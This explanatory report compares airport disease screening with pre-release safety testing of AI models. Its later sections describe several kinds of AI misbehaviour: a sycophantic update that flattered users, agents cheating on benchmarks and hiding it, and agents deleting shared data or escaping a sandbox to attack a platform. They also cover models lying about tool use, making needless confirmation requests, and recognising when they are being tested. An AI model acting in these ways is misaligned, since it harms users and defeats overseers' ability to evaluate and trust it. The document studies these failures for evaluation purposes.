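Under these assumptions, screening at both departure and arrival missed at least a quarter of infected travellers for every virus. Arrival screening missed half to three-quarters of the infected travellers who completed their flights.

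Results from real programmes suggest that even this is optimistic. The model predicted that Sydney's influenza screening would catch 32% of infected travellers, but it caught about 7%. For Auckland, which relied on a questionnaire, the predicted and actual rates were both 6%. That match is only limited support for the model, because the researchers had used Auckland's result to estimate how many travellers answer honestly.

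The model predicted that screening would catch about 50% of Ebola cases, but Gostic and colleagues count three imported cases in the US and UK, all missed. One of the three was a traveller from Liberia whose case prompted the enhanced screening at US airports, according to *The risk of global Ebola virus spread is low*, a study of Ebola cases outside Africa. A screen that catches half of all cases would miss both of the other two a quarter of the time, so the Ebola record is a weak test of the model.

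### Forty-six out of a hundred

In *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (February 2020), Quilty, Clifford and colleagues simulated 100 infected people who planned to fly. Thermal scanners caught 44 of them at departure and another nine on arrival, and 46 got through (95% confidence interval 36 to 58). These figures add up to 99 because of rounding. Without departure screening, arrival screening would have caught 53, about as many as the two together.

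The researchers assumed a 12-hour journey, an average incubation period of 5.2 days and scanners that detect 86% of fevers. They also assumed that 17% of infected people never develop symptoms, based on a single family in which one of six infected members had no symptoms.

On these inputs, a better scanner would achieve little. If the departure scanner caught 44 people at 86% sensitivity, about 51 had a fever when they left. It missed seven of them, and the arrival scanner would catch six of those if the two scanners fail independently. So only about one of the 46 who passed had a fever that both scanners missed, and nearly all the others had no fever to detect. Even at the 70% sensitivity that Gostic and colleagues used, both scanners would miss only about five people with a fever.

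Quilty and colleagues also found that, even with perfect arrival scanners and no symptomless infections, screening would catch more than 90% of infected travellers only if the incubation period were about a tenth as long as the time from first symptoms to severe disease. In their data, the incubation period was more than half as long.

The estimate of 46 is probably too low for early 2020 because the simulated travellers were equally likely to set out at any time between infection and severe illness, as they would be in a stable epidemic. Gostic, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening to prevent the spread*, applied the earlier model to COVID-19 and allowed for epidemic growth. Screening at both departure and arrival then caught a median of only 30% of infected travellers, even if just 5% of cases lacked fever and cough. If half of cases lacked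 them, departure screening alone caught about one in ten. In a stable epidemic, with a quarter of cases lacking these symptoms, the two screens together caught nearly half, much closer to Quilty's result.

In the 2020 model's growing epidemic, nearly two-thirds of infected travellers were undetectable even in the best case, because they had no symptoms and didn't know of any exposure. The two screens caught about 30%, so better scanners and more honest answers could have caught only slightly more.

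Early case records are consistent with this. Among 104 imported cases with known dates, 75 people (72%) fell ill after the day they travelled and another 15 on the day itself. But the records include only people who travelled, so they leave out anyone who felt ill and stayed at home.

The screens also would not have delayed the first undetected arrival for long. In the growing epidemic, the chance of catching at least the first two infected travellers was 2% to 11%, depending on the programme and on how many cases lacked symptoms. The chance of catching the first three was never above 4%.

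### A near-perfect test

By late 2020, countries could screen travellers with PCR (polymerase chain reaction), a much better test than a thermometer. PCR copies a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, so it can find an infection in someone who feels well. Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025) examine how much such a test could achieve at best in *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*. They first posted it in July 2024, and the journal *Epidemiology and Infection* published it in August 2025 with the same main results.

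The simulated test is better than any real one. Results are instant, everybody complies, and it detects every infection once the amount of virus reaches the detection limit of a good PCR test. In each infected traveller, the amount of virus is undetectable at first, then grows exponentially, peaks and declines. Travellers are infectious while the amount is above a certain threshold. The epidemic is growing where the travellers come from, and they are tested at departure.

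Bubar and colleagues then calculate how much of the future transmission comes from travellers whom the test can detect:

1 − E[∫ *R*ᵢ(*t*) φᵢ(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *t*₁] ÷ E[∫ *R*ᵢ(*t*) φᵢ(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to ω]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | one infected traveller |
| *t* | the time between infection and travel |
| *R*ᵢ(*t*) | the number of people whom *i* can be expected to infect after travelling at time *t* |
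| φᵢ(*t*) | how common it is for infected travellers to set out at time *t* after infection |
| *t*₁ | the time at which the test can first detect *i*'s infection |
| ω | the time at which *i* stops being infectious or becomes unable to travel, whichever comes first |
| E[…] | the average over all infected travellers |

*R*ᵢ(*t*) is the area under the traveller's infectiousness curve from time *t* onwards, so it falls as the infection progresses. Multiplying it by φᵢ(*t*) gives more weight to the times when infected people are most likely to travel. The first integral adds up the infections later caused by people who travel before the test can detect them. The second adds up the infections later caused by everyone who travels while still infectious. The first divided by the second is the share of these infections that the test cannot prevent, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share it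 can prevent.

The result could reach 100% only if *t*₁ were zero, meaning that a test could detect an infection from the moment it began. Bubar and colleagues call this the fundamental limit of traveller screening. Its size varies greatly between diseases:

| Disease | Infected travellers detected | Future transmission detectable | Average delay to an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.4 days |
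| Ebola | 10.5% | 9.7% | 3.5 days |
| COVID-19 | 47.8% | 40.2% | 4.8 days |
| Influenza A | 70.9% | 59.8% | 11.1 days |

The last column depends on what counts as an outbreak. For Ebola it is a single local infection, with two infected travellers attempting the journey each month. For the other three diseases it is 100 infections, with one infected traveller a day. The results also vary widely around the averages. Screening delayed influenza by at least a week in 58% of simulations, but made no difference in more than half of the Ebola simulations.

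The figure for SARS is so low because PCR detects that virus late. In the first days of symptoms, 50% to 80% of patients test negative on samples from the nose and throat, possibly because the virus first multiplies deeper in the lungs. Soon afterwards they are in hospital, so there is only a short time when a person is both detectable and well enough to fly. A thermometer might work better than PCR for SARS, since symptoms usually start before PCR can find the virus.

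Even a perfect symptom check would catch fewer than 10% of SARS cases, 9% of COVID-19 cases and 3% of Ebola cases, according to a model cited in the 2024 version of Bubar and colleagues' paper. The COVID-19 figure is far below the 53% that Quilty and colleagues estimated for arrival screening with imperfect scanners. The difference must come from the modellers' other assumptions, so none of these percentages should be taken as exact.

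Bubar's estimates are least certain for SARS, Ebola and influenza, because there are few data on how the amount of virus changes during these infections. The model also leaves out differences in how many people each traveller meets. For Ebola, it omits infections from the bodies of the dead, an important route in past epidemics. But the model's assumptions about the test are generous enough that slow results or missed infections would only lower the estimates.

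### Cases caught and risk removed

In every row of the table, the share of infected travellers detected is higher than the share of transmission prevented. The infections the test misses are mostly recent ones, which have the most transmission still to come, while many of the people it detects have nearly recovered. A PCR test can stay positive after someone has stopped being infectious, so some of the people it detects pose no further risk to others.

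In an invented example, three infected travellers arrive at an airport. The first caught the disease yesterday and would go on to infect 2.5 people on average, the second is in the middle of the illness and would infect 1.0, and the third has almost recovered and would infect 0.1. The test can detect only the second and third.

The test therefore catches two of the three cases, or 67%. The three travellers would have infected 3.6 people in total, and catching those two prevents 1.1 of those infections, or 31%. A test that caught only the recently infected traveller would find half as many cases but prevent 69% of the infections.

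The share of risk removed is the share of cases caught, multiplied by the average harm from a caught case and divided by the average harm across all cases. Here that is 0.67 × 0.55 ÷ 1.2, or 31%. The share of risk removed equals the share of cases caught only if missed cases are as harmful on average as caught ones. The same is true of faults that testers look for in an AI model.

In Bubar's simulations, a traveller with undetected COVID-19 infected 2.5 people on average, compared with 1.8 for a detectable one. For influenza the figures were 1.2 and 0.8, and for Ebola they were nearly equal. For SARS, undetected travellers infected fewer people than detectable ones, 2.6 compared with 2.8, which doesn't fit the claim that detectable transmission is always the smaller share. Only about 155 of the 5,000 simulated SARS travellers were detectable, so chance may explain the difference.

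The gap can be much wider when the test is done earlier. In another COVID-19 simulation, which Bubar and colleagues cite, a PCR test within three days of departure identified 88% of the travellers who were actively infectious on the day of the flight, but reduced total infectious days over the travel period by only 36%.

The share of cases a screening programme catches will therefore usually overstate its effect on an epidemic. Most figures from real airports measure this share, because officials can count cases but cannot observe the infections a detained traveller would have caused.

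### Testing before departure

The best real-world evidence on testing before travel comes from the end of a US testing rule. From December 6, 2021 to June 11, 2022, air passengers to the US had to show a negative COVID-19 test from no more than one day before departure or proof of recent recovery. The CDC collected nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at four airports both before and after the rule ended, so it could compare the two groups.

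*Effect of Predeparture Testing on Postarrival SARS-CoV-2–Positive Test Results* (Bart, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared the last 12 weeks of the predeparture testing rule with the 12 weeks that followed. Laboratories combined the swabs in pools of 5 to 25 and tested each pool once. The share of pools that tested positive was 17.9% under the rule and 28.0% afterwards. The odds of a positive pool were 52% lower under the rule, after adjusting for pool size, airport and the infection rate in the country of departure.

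The 52% figure describes the odds that a pool of swabs tests positive, not the share of infected travellers caught, and a pool is positive whether it contains one infected person or five. By a rough calculation without the adjustments, if every pool had held the median eight swabs, the raw percentages would correspond to about 2.4% of volunteers infected under the rule and 4.0% afterwards, or about 40% lower under the rule. Bubar and colleagues set the 52% beside their own estimate that a test detects 47.8% of people with COVID-19, and treat the similarity as support for the model. But the two numbers measure different things, so their similarity is little evidence for it.

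The study probably understates the effect of taking a test, because only 79% of volunteers reported taking one while the rule applied and 16% still did after it ended. Most of those who named the type had taken a rapid antigen test, which is generally less sensitive than PCR.

Other problems could have made the rule look more effective than it was. Countries were testing their own populations less and less in 2022, so the adjustment for infection rates may have missed part of a real rise over the summer. When the researchers compared only the four weeks on each side of the change, the reduction in the odds shrank to 35% (confidence interval 4% to 56%). They suggest that the smaller sample or continued voluntary testing may explain the smaller reduction. But the epidemic also had less time to change over the shorter period, which is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

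The evidence suggests that the rule substantially reduced the number of infected arrivals but did not keep the virus out, since nearly a fifth of the volunteers' pooled samples were positive even while it was in force.

### Repeated tests and quarantine

Quarantine deals with undetectable infections by waiting until they become detectable or end. In the invented example, officers could hold the recently infected traveller for a few days and test again. They would then find the infection and prevent the 2.5 infections the traveller would have caused. A second test without quarantine prevents fewer infections, because the traveller may infect others before taking it.

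*International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough summary of the early evidence. It is a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, and covers 62 studies up to November 2020, 49 of them modelling studies. The reviewers graded their certainty in each finding on a standard scale from very low to high. The table shows their findings on the share of cases that each measure detected.

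| Measure | Share of cases detected | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom or exposure screening | 1–53% | 4 models | very low |
| Symptom or exposure screening | 0–100%, all but one study below 54% | 9 observational studies | very low |
| PCR testing at the border | 58–90% | 5 observational studies | very low or low |
| Quarantine for 7 days | 51% | 1 model | very low |
| Quarantine for 14 days | 78% | 1 model | very low |
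| Quarantine with screening or tests | 68–92% | 4 observational studies | low |

The review rates PCR testing "very low" in the abstract but "low" in the detailed table. Most people in these studies were on evacuation flights or cruise ships. They may have been infected at different times from ordinary travellers, and they had fewer chances to avoid a test. The reviewers suggest that PCR tests two days after arrival may find more cases than tests on arrival, as one would expect if some infections become detectable in between.

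The reviewers rated one finding "moderate", higher than any in the table. It comes from a single model in which symptom screening around the world reduced cases exported from China by 82%. This result is hard to reconcile with the model's own assumption that screening detects only 35.7% of people with symptoms, and with every other estimate above. The reviewers concluded that symptom screening alone is probably not effective.

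They were more positive about quarantine, provided it is long enough and people comply. In one model, quarantining all arrivals for seven days reduced imported cases by 55%, and 14 days reduced them by 91%. The certainty of this evidence is again very low, but given the length of the incubation period, we would expect a longer quarantine to prevent more imported cases.

Piper, Hollmann and colleagues (2024) updated the evidence to February 2024 for Canada's public health agency in *Effectiveness of border closures/travel restrictions, screening and/or quarantine*. They used a version of the Cochrane method that leaves out nearly all pure modelling studies. Even after three more years of research, the 109 studies they included provide only low or very low certainty evidence. Tests before departure and on arrival reduced the number of infected people who entered, but on their own they largely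 failed to keep out new variants. Results were better when countries combined repeated tests with quarantine and allowed few exemptions.

The effect of each measure is hard to estimate, mainly because governments seldom used one at a time. New Zealand, Australia, Hong Kong and Taiwan delayed the virus longest, and all combined strict border controls with measures such as quarantine, widespread testing or contact tracing. Piper and colleagues conclude that the studies cannot separate the measures' effects. The case for repeated tests and quarantine therefore depends heavily on reasoning about when infections become detectable. That reasoning is sound, but the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

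Quarantine is also expensive to maintain and can cause anxiety and depression, and travellers can infect each other in badly run facilities. Only one study in the 2024 update examined how long quarantine should last. It found that travellers had a 95% probability of being free of COVID-19 infection after 14 days.

The usual quarantine period for Ebola is 21 days. Uganda requires citizens returning from the DRC to quarantine for that long at their own expense, according to ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls* (2026). Having to pay for three weeks of confinement gives people a reason to avoid official crossings or hide where they have been, so quarantine may increase concealment even though it deals best with undetectable infections.

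## What have pre-release evaluations caught, and what appeared only after release?

Pre-release evaluations have led developers to add safeguards to some models and to restrict who can use others. Nobody can calculate a yield like those recorded at airports, because developers don't publish how many models they have held back or changed after a test. The number screened is also unclear, since a company may test many versions of a model during training. If a test leads the company to fix a fault months before launch, that should count as a catch, but outsiders see only an ordinary release.

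Records of faults found after release are no more complete. One public collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, labeled "Reports, not verified events". The compilers took them from GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong, and used a language model to sort them by type and severity. It rated 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. People who post on these sites tend to be programmers, so the collection probably overrepresents coding agents deleting files relative to other failures, such as chatbots giving bad advice to lonely people. No one knows how many sessions the reports were drawn from, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

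### Releases that changed because of tests

Bengio and colleagues describe companies that added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. The companies were acting on an inconclusive result, like an airport doctor who isolates a traveller while waiting for a laboratory test. The tests changed the releases, but these models can't count as confirmed cases because nobody established that they could provide such help.

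Anthropic has gone further and released the same model in two forms. From April 2026 it gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model answers instead.

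These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. US airports flagged about 0.04% of travellers for COVID-19. A developer can tolerate more false alarms than an airport because a flagged user gets a weaker model's answer rather than being held for hours.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement on November 9, 2026, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme, so part of the screening now applies to the customer.

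It is hard to tell how close the model came to stricter treatment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results from the system card, the developer's report of its tests on the model. Participants had 16 hours to work on a research task in one of two scenarios with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the less capable Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

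Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it. This omission is serious because the estimate of working days nearly doubled from one model to the other, and a reader can't tell whether 15 is close to the limit. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's separate decision that the model had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Days earlier METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

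Outside testers' contributions are even harder to trace. The system card for the 5.2 models covers work by METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The security company Gray Swan claims in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* that its research has "directly informed" the safety evaluations of leading models, and lists nine Claude system cards. Informing an evaluation could mean supplying a few attack prompts or finding a fault that delayed the launch. To count a problem as caught, outsiders would need to know what the tester found, when, and what the developer changed before release.

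### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model that was clearly more sycophantic than the one before. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.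 The company weighed the good test results against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and flattery tends to win approval. The update's training had also used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped cause the problem. The same kind of feedback therefore encouraged the fault during training and made it look like an improvement in the test.

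OpenAI had made several other changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, so tests of one change at a time could have missed the problem.

The expert testers noticed something, but there was no rule for how to respond. The evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. Freetown's airport had a similar problem during the Ebola epidemic, when two infected health workers declared their contact with patients but were still allowed to board under the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, even had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025).

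After releasing the update, OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this one, because it expected the effect to be small.

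### Released models that cheat

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but developers leave other faults in place. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

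Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
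| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Eastmoney, a Chinese financial site, reports the two highest figures in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom can't be.

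These results don't prove that the developers' own tests missed the cheating, since a developer may have known about it and released the model anyway. They also come from a few dozen scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so an agent in everyday use may cheat much less often, or more often. Gray Swan has a commercial interest because it sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Still, all of these models were on the market, and the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so a customer can infer very little about whether a model cheats from the fact that its developer released it.

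Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, also reports that all five models the AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of those runs were passes that involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one such benchmark. The two audits covered different runs, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the models, but it is large enough to suggest that cheating can go unnoticed in results that have already been checked.

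This kind of cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a gate based on dangerous abilities would err on the side of caution. If the gate is based on behaviour, the cheating is itself a fault the gate is meant to catch. Strict instructions cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made it worse in four models.

Safeguards that developers judged good enough for release also sometimes fail. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 50 times at 1.4% would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.986^50). Real attempts are not independent, and Eastmoney reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

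### Forecasts checked against real conversations

None of these cases reveals how well pre-release tests predict a model's behaviour in general. To find out, someone has to write down a forecast, wait for the release and count. In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI published the most thorough attempt so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old conversations with a new model to estimate how often it would misbehave. The method has five steps:

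1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

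In most pre-release tests, testers deliberately choose difficult or dangerous prompts. These prompts can show that a model is able to misbehave, but not how often it will. The simulation is more like testing a random sample of passengers than testing only the suspicious ones.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four successive releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violence, or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software built on OpenAI's models, so the main results apply to ordinary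 chat.

Another model, GPT-5, graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it can't recognise some kind of misbehaviour, that kind will be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast will look more accurate than it is.

### Which way the rates moved

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard pre-release test made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 cases across the three model changes. In 13 of these cases, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the standard prompts did so in seven (54%), which is about as good as chance.

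Three of the six wrong predictions from the standard prompts concerned extremist content. The prompts had drawn no unsafe replies on that subject from any of the four models, so they predicted no change. The real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The prompts' zeros were as uninformative as the zeros from airport screening during SARS. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the standard prompts in seven out of ten, a much smaller difference.

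The 92% also depends on hindsight, since nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard prompts were right 16 times.

### How large the rates were

Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts of the rates themselves against a very simple rival, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay exactly as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4 they scored each forecast with

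−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*,

where *p* is the forecast rate, *N* the number of real replies examined and *K* the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. The penalty is heavy when something that the forecast treated as very rare turns out to be common.

The simulation scored better than the simple rival in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p*-value 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation scored better than the standard prompts in six of nine categories (*p*-value 0.047).

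The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes. All figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
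| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the change in lying about tools very well, where assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. It also predicted a large improvement on fabricated facts, but that problem got worse. The simulation would have beaten the simple baseline if fabricated facts were excluded, and lost by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Because two categories affect the average score this much, the overall tie is weak evidence either way.

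The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users. Changes in what users asked about mattered less. They estimate that if the environment had been a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the pipeline, but how much that helps can't be measured until another release.

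Calculator hacking is also the study's only example of a new fault that reached release. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. When they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model, the behaviour showed up, so the method would have caught it in time. That is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

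### When the forecasts were made

OpenAI's researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

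After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made its method look worse. The team had misplaced a figure for fabricated facts in GPT-5.2, recording 74 per 100,000 instead of the true 267.7. The other correction was to the estimates from the standard prompts, and because of it the team says readers should not treat the 0.047 as confirmation.

The original forecasts of March 6 did not convincingly beat either the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64) or the standard prompts (*p* = 0.13). These forecasts deserve more attention than the headline percentages because they are the only ones in the study that OpenAI could have used to gate the release of GPT-5.4.

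### Tests that look like tests

The study's clearest result is that GPT-5.2 could usually tell traditional tests from real use. The researchers showed the model complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from an evaluation or an ordinary user. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, and mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the mislabeled conversations came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

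Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking unprompted about being tested. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. When it did so in the tests, the monitoring models were more likely than in real conversations to judge that the reasoning had affected its decisions.

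The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates on all three measures within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This may be the best argument for the method, since a forecast isn't very useful if the model behaves differently whenever it notices a test.

### Agents, outside auditors and rare failures

Replaying conversations is harder when the model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Faisal recounts a similar incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

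Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair was wrong only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. This shows that the imitation is realistic, at least to another model, but it does not yet show that forecasts for agents are accurate.

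Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with public data. For each model, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons. An outside auditor could learn something useful from this, but the developer still has much better evidence about its own product.

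Even an accurate forecast may not stay accurate. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release may explain part of this.

The simulation also reveals little about very rare failures. The audit found no new kind of misalignment in the sample of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If the audit reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week.

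## What can a pre-release evaluation not detect?

A pre-release evaluation can miss a fault because the fault is too rare to turn up, the testers used the wrong conditions, the model behaved differently under test, or the fault did not exist yet. More testing helps with only some of these, just as a better swab can detect some missed infections but not one that began an hour ago.

| Why the test misses the fault | Would more of the same tests help? | What else could help |
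|---|---|---|
| The fault is rare | Yes, but the number needed may be enormous | Testing where failures are likely, or extrapolating from near-failures |
| The conditions are wrong | No | Testing the product in the form people will use |
| The model treats tests differently | No | Tests that the model can't tell from real use |
| The fault arises after release | No | A new test after the change |

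### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* independent conversations sampled at random from those it will have in real use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = 2.996, so if testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

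A model that gets through a million test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of three per million. If it has 100 million conversations a day after release, it could fail 300 times a day or not at all.

The same formula applies to the example from OpenAI's simulation study, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it in a million test conversations is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release.

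The rule also requires the grader to recognise every failure. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, or 600 failures a day in the example.

Real tests are often smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that used the new model to replay 54,218 past tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 tasks at level 3, which covers actions such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without asking, and none at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none is compatible with one such case in every 18,000 tasks. The simulation also replayed only the last turn of each task, so it might miss a plan that unfolds over many turns.

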